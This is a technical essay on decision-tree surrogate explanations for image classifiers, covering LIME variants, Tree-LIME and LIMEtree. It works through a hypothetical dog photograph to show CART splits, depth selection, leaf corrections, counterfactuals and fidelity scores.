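There is some evidence from tabular data that sampling locally works better than sampling widely and reweighting. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) compared LIME with LEMON, an earlier method that also fits a linear surrogate but samples directly from the region LIME weights most heavily. LEMON's average error was 47% lower than LIME's. Their own method, which combines the same kind of sampling with a nonlinear surrogate, had an error 65% lower than LIME's, so better sampling seems to account for most of the improvement. They scored every method on points from that region, which gives an advantage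 to methods trained there, and they did not test images.

Independent coin tosses also break objects into scattered fragments, because an object usually covers several neighbouring segments. *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Shi, Zhang and Fan, 2020) proposes MPS-LIME, which treats segments as points in a network and links those that touch. It makes one mask for each segment, one for each pair of neighbours and one for each trio in which all three touch each other. This takes far fewer queries than LIME, because 50 segments on a flat image can have at most 144 neighbouring pairs. In the paper's tests on six photographs, MPS-LIME took between 39% and 67% of LIME's running time.

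Shi and colleagues describe masks that show only the chosen segments and hide the rest. These images are even further from the original than LIME's. With three of 50 segments shown, the weight under LIME's formula would be about 0.01. Shi and colleagues fitted a linear surrogate, which can extrapolate from small groups of segments to the full picture by adding coefficients, but a tree cannot do this. If no mask shows more than three segments, none reaches a leaf that requires four, and the tree provides no information about nearly complete images. To use adjacency with a tree, it would be better to reverse the masks and hide the small groups of neighbours.

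### How CART chooses a split

The fitting starts with all the masks in one group. If the tree stopped there, it would predict the same number for every mask, namely the weighted average $v_S$ of the classifier's probabilities in the group $S$. The weighted squared error of that prediction is

$$E(S) = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\,(p_i - v_S)^2$$

CART then tries each segment in turn. It divides the group into $S_1$, the masks that show the segment, and $S_0$, the masks that hide it, and calculates how much the error would fall:

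$$\text{reduction} = E(S) - E(S_1) - E(S_0) = \frac{W_1 W_0}{W_1 + W_0}\,(v_1 - v_0)^2$$

where $W_1$ and $W_0$ are the total weights of the two subgroups and $v_1$ and $v_0$ are their averages. CART splits on the segment with the largest reduction, then repeats the search separately within each subgroup. *AI Meets Plasticity* (2026), a survey of machine learning in materials research, describes the same rule for regression trees in general, where the program must also search for the best threshold on each feature. With masks there is no threshold to find, because every input is either 0 or 1.

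The right-hand side of the formula is large only when the average probability differs between the masks that show a segment and those that hide it, and both groups have a reasonable share of the weight. The tree can therefore split on a segment hidden in half of the masks instead of one that has a larger effect but is hidden in only a few.

CART is greedy, so it chooses the best split at each step without checking whether a different one would lead to a better tree overall. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* explains that this is normal practice because finding the optimal tree is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case, but faster computers have encouraged exact algorithms in recent years.

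The greedy search fails most clearly when two segments matter only in combination. Suppose the classifier returns 0.9 when A and B are both shown or both hidden, and 0.1 when just one of them is shown. The average is 0.5 whether A is shown or hidden, and likewise for B, so splitting on either one removes no error. A program that stops when the best reduction is too small will stop immediately, even though a tree with two levels would be exact. Such an exact balance is unlikely in a photograph, but weaker versions can still make a useful split rank below less useful ones. With few segments, the user can score every two-level tree instead. Eight segments allow only 8 × 7 × 7 = 392 trees with two full levels of splits, which a computer can score almost instantly.

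### The calculation by hand

A hypothetical classifier returns the probability of "dog" for a photograph divided into three segments: the dog's head, its body and the grass. The mask 110 shows the head and body and hides the grass.

| Mask (head, body, grass) | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|
| 111 | 0.9 |
| 110 | 0.9 |
| 101 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.6 |
| 011 | 0.3 |
| 010 | 0.1 |
| 001 | 0.1 |
| 000 | 0.1 |

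The data include all eight masks, each with a weight of 1. The average probability is 0.45, and the total squared error around it is 0.84.

CART first compares the possible root splits. Each segment is shown in four masks and hidden in four, so the reduction is $\frac{4 \times 4}{8} = 2$ times the squared difference between the two averages.

| Split on | Average when shown | Average when hidden | Reduction in error |
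|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Body | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Grass | 0.475 | 0.425 | 0.005 |

Splitting on the head reduces the error by far the most. The four masks that show the head have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, which leaves an error of 0.09. Splitting these masks on the body removes all of that error, and splitting them on the grass removes none.

Among the four masks that hide the head, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, with an error of 0.03. Splitting on the body gives averages of 0.2 and 0.1 and removes 0.01. Splitting on the grass also gives averages of 0.2 and 0.1 and also removes 0.01. The classifier gives its higher answer only when both are shown, so neither segment has a better claim than the other. The program still has to pick one, and scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, breaks such ties at random unless the user fixes the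 random seed. Choosing the body gives this tree:

```
Head shown?
├── yes: Body shown?
│        ├── yes: 0.90
│        └── no:  0.60
└── no:  Body shown?
         ├── yes: 0.20
         └── no:  0.10
```

The tree does not include the grass, even though showing the grass raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3 when the head is hidden and the body is shown. If the program had broken the tie on the right-hand side in favor of the grass, the tree would have contained all three segments and fitted equally well.

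Using LIME's weights instead of equal ones leaves the splits unchanged and changes only one leaf, which has the value 0.20 and contains masks 011 and 010. Mask 011 shows two of the three segments and has a weight of 0.76, while 010 shows one and has a weight of 0.24, so the leaf's value rises to 0.25. Body and grass remain tied because 010 and 001 show the same number of segments and therefore get the same weight.

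### When a linear surrogate fits better

A linear surrogate fitted to the same eight masks has a baseline of 0.025 and coefficients of 0.6 for the head, 0.2 for the body and 0.05 for the grass. When every mask is in the data with equal weight, each coefficient is the difference between the two averages in the table of root splits. The tree therefore splits first on the segment with the largest linear coefficient, and the two surrogates differ only below the root.

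The table compares them by $R^2$.

| Surrogate | Remaining squared error | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of depth 1 | 0.12 | 0.857 |
| Linear | 0.035 | 0.958 |
| Tree of depth 2 | 0.02 | 0.976 |
| Tree of depth 3 | 0 | 1.000 |

The linear surrogate fits much better than the one-split tree and slightly worse than the depth-2 tree. The depth-2 tree's small advantage is weak evidence for trees, because the invented classifier has interactions built into it, which should favor them. The depth-2 tree is exactly right on six of the eight masks and wrong by 0.1 on the other two, while the linear model makes smaller errors spread over all eight.

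The gap between the two surrogates can be much larger in either direction. Suppose ten segments each add 0.09 to a baseline of 0.05, independently of the others. A linear surrogate with ten coefficients and a baseline is exact. Each segment accounts for a tenth of the variance, and each level of splits in a tree can remove only one segment's share, so a tree of depth 3, with eight leaves, explains 30% of the variance. An exact tree needs ten levels and 1,024 leaves.

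The opposite extreme is a classifier that needs several segments at once. Garreau and Mardaoui study a simple detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape extends over $p$ segments and hiding any one of them makes the detector return 0, LIME gives each a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$. They confirmed this on a handwritten digit with 1,000 masks. When all masks are weighted equally, those coefficients explain only $p/(2^p - 1)$ of the variance in the detector's output, which is 43% for three segments and 16% for five. A tree with $p + 1$ leaves reproduces the detector exactly by checking the segments one after another and predicting 0 as soon as one is hidden.

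A photograph may contain both patterns, with several parts of an animal adding evidence independently while one small object depends on two adjacent segments. Shrestha and colleagues argue against tree surrogates, saying that trees predict less accurately and struggle with non-linear relationships. That objection has more force for tabular data, where a tree has to approximate smooth curves with steps, than for masks, where each input has only two values. It still applies when segments contribute additively, because a shallow tree fits that case badly. Once the classifier has scored the masked images, fitting a second surrogate takes a fraction of a second, so it makes sense to fit both a tree and a linear model and compare them on the same masks. If the linear model fits about as well as a tree of readable size, it is usually the simpler choice.

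### How Tree-LIME chooses its depth

Shi and colleagues, who introduced Tree-LIME in 2019, weight each mask by $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the pixels of the original and masked images, rather than between their masks as in LIME. Hiding a large, contrasting segment therefore reduces a mask's weight more than hiding a small one. The weights also depend on the fill. With a mean-colour fill, an image with only flat sky hidden counts as almost identical to the original.

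Their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Segment the image, draw masks and query the classifier as in LIME, storing each mask with its probability and weight.
2. Fit a CART tree with a maximum depth of 1.
3. Compare the tree's prediction for the unaltered photograph with the classifier's own probability.
4. If the difference is larger than a tolerance $\delta$, fit a new tree that is one level deeper. Stop when the difference is small enough or the tree reaches a maximum depth.

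(The published pseudocode has the inequality the other way round, so that the loop continues while the error is below $\delta$. This must be a slip, because the text asks for the shallowest tree within the permitted error.)

In the dog example, the depth-1 tree predicts 0.75 for the full picture and the classifier returns 0.9. The tree therefore needs depth 2, where its prediction is exact, to meet a tolerance of 0.05, but the single split on the head would be enough for a tolerance of 0.2.

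This rule is weak because it tests the tree on only one image. A tree can predict the classifier's output perfectly for the unaltered photograph and still be badly wrong about what happens when something is hidden, which is what the explanation is meant to show. The depth-2 tree passes with an error of zero, although it predicts 0.2 for a mask to which the classifier gives 0.3. The rule can also require very large trees. For the classifier with ten equal additive effects, a tree of depth $j$ has an error of $0.45 - 0.045j$ on the unaltered photograph, so a tolerance of 0.05 requires nine levels.

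Shi and colleagues also express the aim as a formula, in which the best tree minimises the weighted squared error plus the depth. Taken literally, this makes the best tree depend on how many masks the user draws, because the error is a sum over masks and the depth is not. With the eight equally weighted masks of the dog example, the total is 0.84 for no splits and 0.12 + 1 = 1.12 for one split, so the best tree would have no splits. With 1,000 masks in the same proportions, the errors are 125 times as large and the best tree would have depth 3. The step-by-step algorithm avoids this by using only the tolerance.

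### How LIMEtree chooses its depth

Sokol and Flach remove the dependence on sample size by putting both parts of the objective on a scale from 0 to 1. They minimise

$$\mathcal{L} + \Omega, \qquad \Omega = \frac{\text{depth}}{d} \quad \text{or} \quad \Omega = \frac{\text{leaves}}{2^d}$$

For a single class, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted average of the squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(p_i - g_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i}$$

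where $g_i$ is the tree's prediction for mask $i$. For several classes, they add up the squared errors of all the classes for each mask and halve the sum, which keeps the loss between 0 and 1.

They suggest measuring complexity by depth if someone will look at the tree or read rules from it, and by the number of leaves, or a mixture of the two, if the tree is lopsided. In the dog example, an exact tree needs one further split on grass, where the head is hidden and the body is shown. The tree then has the maximum depth of 3, for a score of 1, but only five of the eight possible leaves, for a score of 0.625.

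Weighting the two terms equally works poorly in practice because squared errors between probabilities are small. In the dog example, the loss is 0.105 with no splits, 0.015 at depth 1 and 0.0025 at depth 2. Each level of depth adds 1/3 to the complexity term, so a tree with no splits again has the lowest total. Sokol and Flach's actual procedure instead adds splits step by step and stops as soon as the loss is no greater than a limit $\epsilon$ that the user sets.

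The square root of $\epsilon$ roughly indicates the typical error allowed. A limit of 0.01 allows typical errors of about 10 percentage points, and a limit of 0.0025 allows about 5. In the dog example, the tree grows to depth 2 with $\epsilon = 0.01$ but stops at depth 1 with $\epsilon = 0.02$. Unlike Tree-LIME's tolerance, this limit covers every mask in the neighbourhood. However, it applies to the average error, so a tree can meet it and still be far off on a small group of masks.

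Sokol and Flach offer two further versions. The first grows the tree in the same way, then replaces the average in each leaf with the classifier's output for the mask that hides the fewest segments among those reaching that leaf. In the depth-2 dog tree, the leaf for "head hidden, body shown" changes from 0.2 to 0.3, the classifier's output for mask 011. The tree as a whole fits worse, with $R^2$ falling from 0.976 to 0.952, just below that of the linear surrogate.

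The second version has no depth limit. If the data contain every mask and the tree has a leaf for each one, it reproduces the classifier's output for every mask exactly. Sokol and Flach describe this as extreme overfitting, which is harmless here because the tree never has to predict the output for a mask it has not seen. The tree is effectively a lookup table. With more than a few segments, it is too large to read as a diagram, but a program can still use it to answer questions. Computing time is not an obstacle, since fitting up to depth 20 took less time than fitting LIME's linear models for three classes, and fitting to depth 40 took about a quarter of a second more.

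### Why one tree for several classes is more consistent

Suppose the invented classifier also returns a probability for "sheep". When the grass is visible, that probability is 0.5 if the head is hidden, 0.3 for mask 101 and 0.1 for mask 111. It is 0.1 for every mask that hides the grass.

If the user fits a separate depth-1 tree to each class, the "dog" tree splits on the head and predicts 0.75 when the head is shown, while the "sheep" tree splits on the grass and predicts 0.35 when the grass is shown. Mask 101 shows both, so the predictions for it add up to 1.10, whereas the classifier outputs 0.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "sheep". Each prediction is a correct average, but the averages are taken over different groups of masks, so comparing or adding them is meaningless.

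A multi-output tree has to choose one split for both classes. CART adds up the reductions in squared error, which come to 0.765 for the head and 0.13 for the grass, and splits on the head. Each leaf then holds two averages over the same masks:

| | Dog | Sheep |
|---|---|---|
| Head shown | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Head hidden | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The columns show that hiding the head lowers the average for "dog" and raises the average for "sheep", so "sheep" now has the higher average. Neither separate tree shows this comparison, because the "sheep" tree does not include the head.

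In exchange for this consistency, the shared tree fits some classes worse than their own trees would. At depth 1 it fits "sheep" worse, since grass was the better split for that class. The loss of fit mainly affects classes with low probabilities. A class whose probability never varies by more than 0.02 has a variance of at most 0.0001, while one that swings between 0.3 and 0.7 can have a variance of 0.04, or 400 times as much. The second class will therefore determine nearly all the splits. For a user who cares about a class with small changes, that class's own tree may be more informative, as long as the user doesn't compare its leaf values with another tree's.

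### How quickly the samples run out

Each level of a tree divides the masks again. With fair coin tosses, 1,000 masks split into groups of about 500 at depth 1, 250 at depth 2, 125 at depth 3, 62 at depth 4 and 31 at depth 5. The masks in a group agree on the segments along their path but differ in the others, so their probabilities vary, and the average of a small group is unreliable.

A group at depth 4 might contain 62 masks for which the classifier's probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2. Splitting it on a segment that has no effect will still produce two averages that differ by chance, typically by about 0.05. With 50 segments in the image, CART tries the 46 not already used to form the group and keeps the one with the largest difference. If none of them has any effect, that difference will still be about 0.12, so the tree will contain a split that looks like an effect of 12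 percentage points but is due entirely to chance. A second run with new masks would probably put a different segment there.

One safeguard is to set a minimum leaf size. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), which compares surrogates for random forests (models that combine many trees), requires each leaf of its comparison tree to hold at least 10% of the observations. With 1,000 masks, each leaf must hold at least 100, so the tree can have no more than ten leaves, which limits an evenly divided tree to depth 3. Drawing more masks also helps, but the number needed doubles with each level. Keeping 100 masks in each leaf at depth 5 takes about 3,200.

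Using fewer segments can remove the sampling error, because the data can then include every possible mask. With eight segments there are 256 masks, and a leaf at depth 5 holds eight of them. That is far fewer than the 31 above, but those eight are all the masks that fit the path, so their average has no sampling error. Even a small difference between two leaves is then a real difference in how the classifier responds to those masked images.

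## Reading splits, paths and leaf values

The depth-2 tree for the invented dog photograph has four leaves. It predicts 0.90 when both the head and body are shown, 0.60 when only the head is, 0.20 when only the body is, and 0.10 when neither is. Each number summarises a group of masked images, so reading the tree correctly requires knowing which images are in each group.

### What a split means

At the root, the probability of "dog" averages 0.75 over the masks that show the head and 0.15 over those that hide it, so showing the head raises the average by 0.60. The data contain every mask with equal weight, so each mask that shows the head can be paired with an otherwise identical mask that hides it. The outputs in the four pairs differ by 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, which also averages 0.60.

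A split lower down covers only the masks that reach it. Showing the body adds 0.30 on average when the head is visible and 0.10 when it is not. The 0.10 is the average of one pair that differs by 0.2 and another that does not differ. Any description of a lower split should therefore include the conditions above it.

The order of the splits need not match anything inside the network, and trees with different orders can make the same predictions. If the dog tree split on the body first and then, on both sides, on the head, it would have the same four leaves and predict the same number for every mask. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) gives a similar example, in which two trees test whether two conditions both hold. The trees check the conditions in opposite orders, and both orders are equally justified.

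A segment that is missing from the tree may still matter to the classifier, as the grass does in the dog photograph. The earlier classifier that returns 0.9 if either A or B is visible and 0.1 otherwise is a more extreme case. A tree with one split might use A, predicting 0.9 when A is shown and 0.5 when it is hidden. B does not appear in this tree, even though it matters exactly as much as A to the classifier. In their drawings of trees, Sokol and Flach shade in blue the segments that a node leaves open, and explain that these can be shown or hidden without affecting the explanation. Showing or hiding them does not change the tree's prediction, but it can change the classifier's output a great deal.

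Weights make a split harder to interpret. With LIME's default weights, the average probability of "dog" for the dog photograph is 0.58 across masks that show the grass and 0.69 across masks that hide it. Showing the grass therefore appears to lower the probability, although it never does so between two masks that differ only in the grass. The averages differ this way because 61% of the weight among the grass-hidden masks belongs to a single mask, 110, which shows the whole dog and has a probability of 0.9. Among the grass-shown masks, a larger share of the weight belongs to masks with part of the dog missing.

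The two sides of a weighted split can therefore differ in which other segments are visible. The distortion is slight with 50 segments, because showing one more segment changes the weights of nearly all the sampled masks by a similar factor, but it can reverse the sign when there are only a handful. A user who has queried every mask can avoid the problem by averaging the differences between paired masks.

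### Paths as rules

The path from the root to a leaf can be written as a rule, such as "if the head is shown and the body is hidden, predict 0.60". *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) describes each path as sufficient for the prediction at its leaf. In a surrogate, the path is sufficient only for the tree's prediction, and the classifier may return a different value for an image that satisfies the rule.

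A path can also contain conditions that its prediction does not need. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) finds one in a small textbook tree that separates crosses from circles. The tree first checks whether $y$ is above 0.73 and, if it is not, whether $x$ is above 0.64. A "yes" to either question leads to the same class. The path for a "yes" to the second question therefore contains an unnecessary condition, because when $x$ is above 0.64 the value of $y$ makes no difference. (The paper's note has the two letters the wrong way round, which does not fit its own finding that the third path has nothing to spare.)

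Such a condition can be misleading in an image explanation. An exact tree for the A-or-B classifier contains the path "A hidden, B shown", which predicts 0.9. The prediction is also 0.9 when both are shown, so hiding A doesn't raise it, though a reader could easily conclude from the path that it does. The path includes "A hidden" only because the tree happened to split on A first.

State and colleagues distinguish a path's rule from a sufficient reason, which is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. Here the sufficient reason is "B shown". To find one, the user can drop a condition from the path and check every leaf that becomes reachable. If they all give the same prediction, the condition was unnecessary.

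Leaf values in a regression tree are seldom exactly equal, so the user first has to decide what counts as the same prediction. In the dog tree, the two leaves that "head shown" can reach hold 0.90 and 0.60, so "head shown" is enough for a prediction above 0.5 but not for a prediction of 0.90.

### What a leaf value is an average of

The leaf "head hidden, body shown" has a value of 0.20, the average of the classifier's outputs for its two masks, 0.3 and 0.1. Applying LIME's weights raises the value to 0.25, although the images are the same. A leaf value therefore depends on which masks the user sampled and how much weight each one has.

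When a surrogate tree predicts labels, the number at a leaf estimates how often the classifier gives the same label as the tree, as State and colleagues explain. In a regression tree, the leaf value is an average of the classifier's outputs, so a value of 0.20 does not mean that the classifier answers "dog" for one masked image in five. For example, outputs of 0.3 and 0.1 average to 0.20, but if "dog" needs more than one half to win, the classifier does not answer "dog" in either case.

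The leaf value is also not the chance that the label is correct, because fitting the tree never involves comparing an output with the true label. For a husky in snow, a tree fitted to the badly trained wolf detector described earlier would have high values for "wolf", and those values could match the detector's outputs perfectly even though the label is wrong.

An average also doesn't show how much the outputs vary. A leaf value of 0.50 could come from masks that all give 0.5, or from masks of which half give 0 and half give 1. Printing the number of masks and the lowest and highest output next to each leaf value helps distinguish these cases. The dog tree's 0.90 leaf would then read "2 masks, 0.9 to 0.9", and its 0.20 leaf would read "2 masks, 0.1 to 0.3".

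### Replacing the average with one real answer

Sokol and Flach's correction, the LIMEtree variant described earlier, replaces each leaf's averages with the classifier's output for the mask that reaches the leaf and hides the fewest segments. Each leaf has exactly one such mask, because it hides only the segments that the path requires to be hidden.

In the dog tree, the four masks are 111, 101, 011 and 001, and only the 0.20 leaf changes. Its new value of 0.30 is exact for mask 011 but wrong by 0.2 for mask 010. Before the correction, it was wrong by 0.1 for both. The leaf's squared error therefore doubles, from 0.02 to 0.04. In general, replacing a leaf's average $v$ with another value $u$ adds

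$$W\,(u - v)^2$$

to the weighted squared error, where $W$ is the total weight of the masks in the leaf. The average is by definition the value with the smallest squared error, so the correction can never improve the overall fit to the masks used to grow the tree. In Sokol and Flach's tests on images, corrected trees had to be deeper than uncorrected ones to match the classifier about as closely.

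The correction also changes what the leaves mean. An uncorrected leaf is an average over images in which the segments not on its path may be hidden or visible. A corrected leaf is the result for a single image in which all of those segments are visible. In the corrected dog tree, the leaf values are 0.9 with nothing hidden, 0.6 without the body, 0.3 without the head and 0.1 without either. These values are often more useful for understanding the original photograph, because they hide as little of it as possible. However, the splits are still based on the averages. The grass is visible in all four images, so the corrected tree doesn't show the effect of hiding it.

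This correction works only for leaves. The original photograph is the least-hidden image for the root, for the node "head shown" and for the leaf "head shown, body shown", so overwriting their values would set all three to 0.9.

### What the fidelity guarantees cover

Sokol and Flach state the benefit of the correction as a lemma on structural fidelity. Let $M_T$ be the set of least-hidden masks for tree $T$, one per leaf. If removing segments is deterministic, the corrected tree satisfies

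$$g_c(m) = p_c(m) \quad \text{for every mask } m \in M_T \text{ and every explained class } c$$

where $g_c(m)$ is the tree's value and $p_c(m)$ is the classifier's probability. The proof is short, since the program copied the values from the classifier. The condition rules out random fills, and the classifier must also return the same output each time it receives the same image.

Their statement requires a one-to-one match between masks and images, but the result only needs each mask to always produce one fixed image. If a segment is already solid black and the fill is black, two masks produce the same image. This does no harm, because both masks then have the same output.

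The lemma covers only as many masks as the tree has leaves. That is four of eight masks for the dog tree, and four of 256 for a depth-2 tree over eight segments. Sokol and Flach describe the result as full fidelity for explanations derived from the tree's structure, but warn that it does not extend to arbitrary what-if questions.

In a complete tree (the lookup table described earlier), every mask is the least-hidden one in its own leaf, so the guarantee extends to all $2^d$ masks. A tree can be exact without being complete, since five leaves are enough to reproduce all eight outputs in the dog example.

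### The tennis ball and the two retrievers

Sokol and Flach's example of a photograph of a dog and a ball shows how much a small tree can leave out. The network gives the photograph 99.28% for "tennis ball", 0.67% for "golden retriever" and 0.04% for "Labrador retriever". Sokol and Flach divide the photograph into eight segments and hide segments by blacking them out. Segment 8 contains the ball. Segments 2 and 7 mostly cover the area around the ball but probably include some of its pixels, such as the white stripe in segment 2. Segment 3 is the dog's face, and segment 1 may show its long coat.

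The tree is limited to depth 2 for display. The root splits on whether the ball is shown. If it is, the tree next splits on segment 7, and "tennis ball" is the top class either way. If the ball is hidden, the tree next splits on the face. "Labrador retriever" leads if the face is hidden, and "golden retriever" leads very narrowly if the face is shown.

A reader of this tree would expect the network to give the two breeds similar probabilities once the ball is hidden. But when Sokol and Flach queried the network with only segment 8 hidden, it returned 97% for "golden retriever".

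Both results can be right, because the leaf covers every mask that hides segment 8 and shows segment 3. If the tree was fitted to all 256 masks, as in Sokol and Flach's main experiments on images, the leaf covers 64 of them. Most of these also hide several other segments. Sokol and Flach also give the network's outputs for other masks, which they found using a complete tree. The table matches these outputs to the leaves of the depth-2 tree.

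| Hidden segments | Top class for this image | Leaf in the depth-2 tree | Top class in that leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tennis ball (99.28%) | 8 shown, 7 shown | Tennis ball |
| 1 to 6 | Tennis ball (97%) | 8 shown, 7 shown | Tennis ball |
| 2 to 7 | Tennis ball | 8 shown, 7 hidden | Tennis ball |
| 2, 3 and 7 | Golden retriever (54%) | 8 shown, 7 hidden | Tennis ball |
| 8 | Golden retriever (97%) | 8 hidden, 3 shown | Golden retriever, narrowly |
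| 1 and 8 | Tennis ball | 8 hidden, 3 shown | Golden retriever, narrowly |
| 1, 2, 7 and 8 | Labrador retriever (98%) | 8 hidden, 3 shown | Golden retriever, narrowly |

The last three images share a leaf, but each has a different top class, and two of those classes have a probability close to 1. The leaf's near-tie between the breeds comes from averaging, not from uncertainty in the network's predictions. Correcting the leaf would have replaced the near-tie with 97% for "golden retriever", because the least-hidden mask in that leaf hides only the ball. That would be right for the first of the three images and badly wrong for the other two.

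The same three rows suggest how the network might tell the classes apart. With the ball hidden, the coat in segment 1 may lead the network to answer "golden retriever". Without the coat, the remaining pieces of the ball in segments 2 and 7 may be enough for "tennis ball". When those are hidden too, the face remains and the network answers "Labrador retriever". LIME's linear explanations partly fit this account, since they give segment 1 a positive effect on "golden retriever" and segment 2 a negative effect on "Labrador retriever". The account is still a guess from three images, but one more query would test it. If it is right, hiding segments 2, 7 and 8 while keeping segment 1 should give "golden retriever".

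### Reading off rules and examples

In the complete tree, Sokol and Flach looked for the path with the highest probability of "Labrador retriever". That path hides segments 1, 2, 7 and 8, shows segments 3 to 6 and ends at a leaf with a probability of 98%. It has the form of a rule, but it describes only one image because it fixes all eight segments. A path with two conditions covers 64 masks, but its prediction may be wrong for many of them. Long rules are still easy to present for images, since the user can look at the masked photograph instead of reading a list of ones and zeros.

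They also searched for the masks that hide the most segments while the network still answers "tennis ball". Three masks tie, each showing the ball's segment and one of segments 1, 3 and 7. No mask with a single visible segment gives "tennis ball", so the ball's segment is not enough by itself.

These minimal pictures are examples rather than sufficient reasons, because showing more of the photograph can change the classifier's answer. Showing only segments 1 and 8 on a black background gives "tennis ball", but adding segments 4, 5 and 6 changes the answer to "golden retriever", as the fourth row of the table shows.

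### What-if questions and counterfactuals

To answer a what-if question from the tree, the user writes down the mask, follows its path and reads the leaf value. For example, hiding the head and the grass gives mask 010. The original dog tree gives 0.20 for this mask, the corrected tree gives 0.30 and the classifier gives 0.1.

For a question about one particular image, it is better to query the classifier. Sokol and Flach recommend this for incomplete trees, if the user has access to the classifier and queries don't take too many resources. If the data include every mask, the answer is already in the recorded outputs.

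The tree is more useful for questions about a group of images than about a single image. "What if the head were hidden?" could be either kind of question. If only the head is hidden, the answer is the classifier's output for that image, 0.3. If the rest of the picture can vary while the head is hidden, the answer is the average output in the node below the root, 0.15.

A counterfactual runs in the other direction. The user names a different output and asks for the smallest change that would produce it. State and colleagues prefer the term "contrastive explanation", because "counterfactual" has a separate meaning in statistical work on causality. For masks, the smallest change is usually the one that hides the fewest segments. The search goes through four steps:

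1. List the leaves that have the desired output.
2. Discard any whose path conflicts with the user's conditions, such as keeping the ball visible.
3. Count how many segments each remaining path requires to be hidden, and choose the path with the fewest.
4. Query the classifier on the least-hidden mask for that leaf.

The last step is necessary with an uncorrected tree. Suppose the user wants to bring the probability of "dog" below 0.25. In the dog tree, hiding only the head appears sufficient because that leaf has a value of 0.20, but the classifier returns 0.3 for that image, so the counterfactual fails. The same leaf has a value of 0.30 in the corrected tree, so the search continues to hiding both the head and body, for which the classifier returns 0.1.

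With a corrected tree, every counterfactual found this way is valid, but it may not be the smallest. Hiding a segment that isn't in the tree might change the answer with less damage to the image, but the search would never find it. The tree may also contain no counterfactual when one exists. In the tennis-ball photograph, Sokol and Flach asked what would make the network answer "golden retriever" with the ball still visible. The depth-2 tree has no such leaf, because "tennis ball" leads in both leaves where segment 8 is shown. The complete tree shows that hiding segments 2, 3 and 7 works, but only just, at 54%.

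Counterfactuals also depend on how the image was divided. In an earlier version of the tennis-ball case, from the 2020 preprint, Sokol and Flach merged some of the automatic segments by hand. Hiding two segments next to the ball was then enough for the network to predict "golden retriever" with 91% probability. They also tested whether the network could still predict "tennis ball" with the ball's segment hidden. No mask achieved this with the merged segments, but hiding segments 1 and 8 did with the later segmentation. A statement such as "without the ball, the network cannot predict tennis ball" therefore applies only to the segmentation and fill used.

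### Adding up the classes in a leaf

If a classifier's probabilities never add up to more than 1, neither do the class averages in one leaf of a shared tree, though values from separate trees can. The same limit applies to a corrected leaf, because all its values come from one output. The total can exceed 1 if the classifier scores each class independently, as some networks do when a picture can have several labels. If a shared tree for an ordinary classifier gives a total above 1 by more than rounding error, the likely cause is a bug, which the rescaling that Sokol and Flach propose would hide.

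A total below 1 is normal, and the missing amount is the average combined probability of the classes the tree leaves out. In the 2020 version of the tennis-ball case, hiding the ball and two other segments made "volcano" the network's top class, with 17%. No other class can have had more, so "tennis ball" and the two retrievers together had at most 51%. Rescaling their values to add up to 1 would make one of them look like the network's answer. It is better to leave the values as they are and show the remainder as "other classes".

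## Measuring how well the tree matches the classifier

Every rule, what-if answer and counterfactual taken from a tree relies on the tree's predictions being close to the classifier's. Fidelity measures how close they are on a stated set of masked images. The same tree can match the classifier exactly on one set and poorly on another.

### Which masks to score

The simplest measure is the difference between the classifier's probability for the unaltered photograph and the tree's prediction for the corresponding mask, which is all ones. Tree-LIME uses it to choose the tree's depth. The depth-2 dog tree has an error of zero by this measure, but a total squared error of 0.02 on the other seven masks.

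It is better to measure the tree's error on all the masks used to fit it, with the same weighted average of squared errors that LIMEtree uses. For the dog tree with equal weights, this loss is 0.0025, so the typical error is its square root, about 5 percentage points.

When the masks are only a sample, this score makes the tree look more accurate than it is, because CART chose the splits and leaf values to make the score small on those masks. Suppose the dog data lacked mask 011, which shows the body and grass without the head. CART would then fit the other seven masks exactly with three leaves, and would predict 0.1 for every mask that hides the head. The classifier's output for 011 is 0.3, so the tree would be wrong by 0.2 on that mask.

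Chance splits have the same effect in larger samples. In the earlier group of 62 masks, the best of 46 irrelevant segments appeared to change the probability by 12 percentage points. Splitting on that segment lowers the group's squared error by about 9% on the masks used to fit the tree. On new masks, it raises the error by about 9%, because each side's prediction is about 0.06 away from the true average.

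A fair score therefore requires masks that were not used to fit the tree but were drawn and weighted in the same way as those that were. Shrestha and colleagues did the equivalent for tabular data, generating 50,000 points around each record to score the surrogates. With images, each new mask requires a query to the classifier, so a few hundred is more realistic.

The fresh masks must also differ from the old ones. After 1,000 random draws, about 98% of further draws would repeat an earlier mask if the image has eight segments, about 39% if it has 11, and fewer than 0.1% if it has 20. When there are few segments, it is better to query every mask and report the exact loss, since no unseen masks are left to predict.

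### Why the baseline is a constant

A loss of 0.0025 is impressive only if the classifier's outputs vary a lot. If they all lie between 0.48 and 0.52, a tree with no splits that predicts 0.50 for everything has a loss of at most 0.0004, and it explains nothing. $R^2$ takes this into account by comparing the surrogate with a constant:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(p_i - g_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i\,(p_i - \bar{p})^2}$$

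Here $p_i$ is the classifier's output for mask $i$, $g_i$ is the surrogate's prediction, $w_i$ is the weight and $\bar{p}$ is the weighted average output. The constant $\bar{p}$ is the best single prediction without knowing which segments are hidden, so any improvement on it must come from that information. In the dog example, the constant has a loss of 0.105 and the depth-2 tree has a loss of 0.0025, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.976.

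An $R^2$ of 1 means the tree matches the classifier exactly, 0 means it does no better than the constant prediction, and a negative value means it does worse. A CART tree can't score below 0 on the masks used to fit it, because its leaf values are averages, so a negative score can appear only on new masks.

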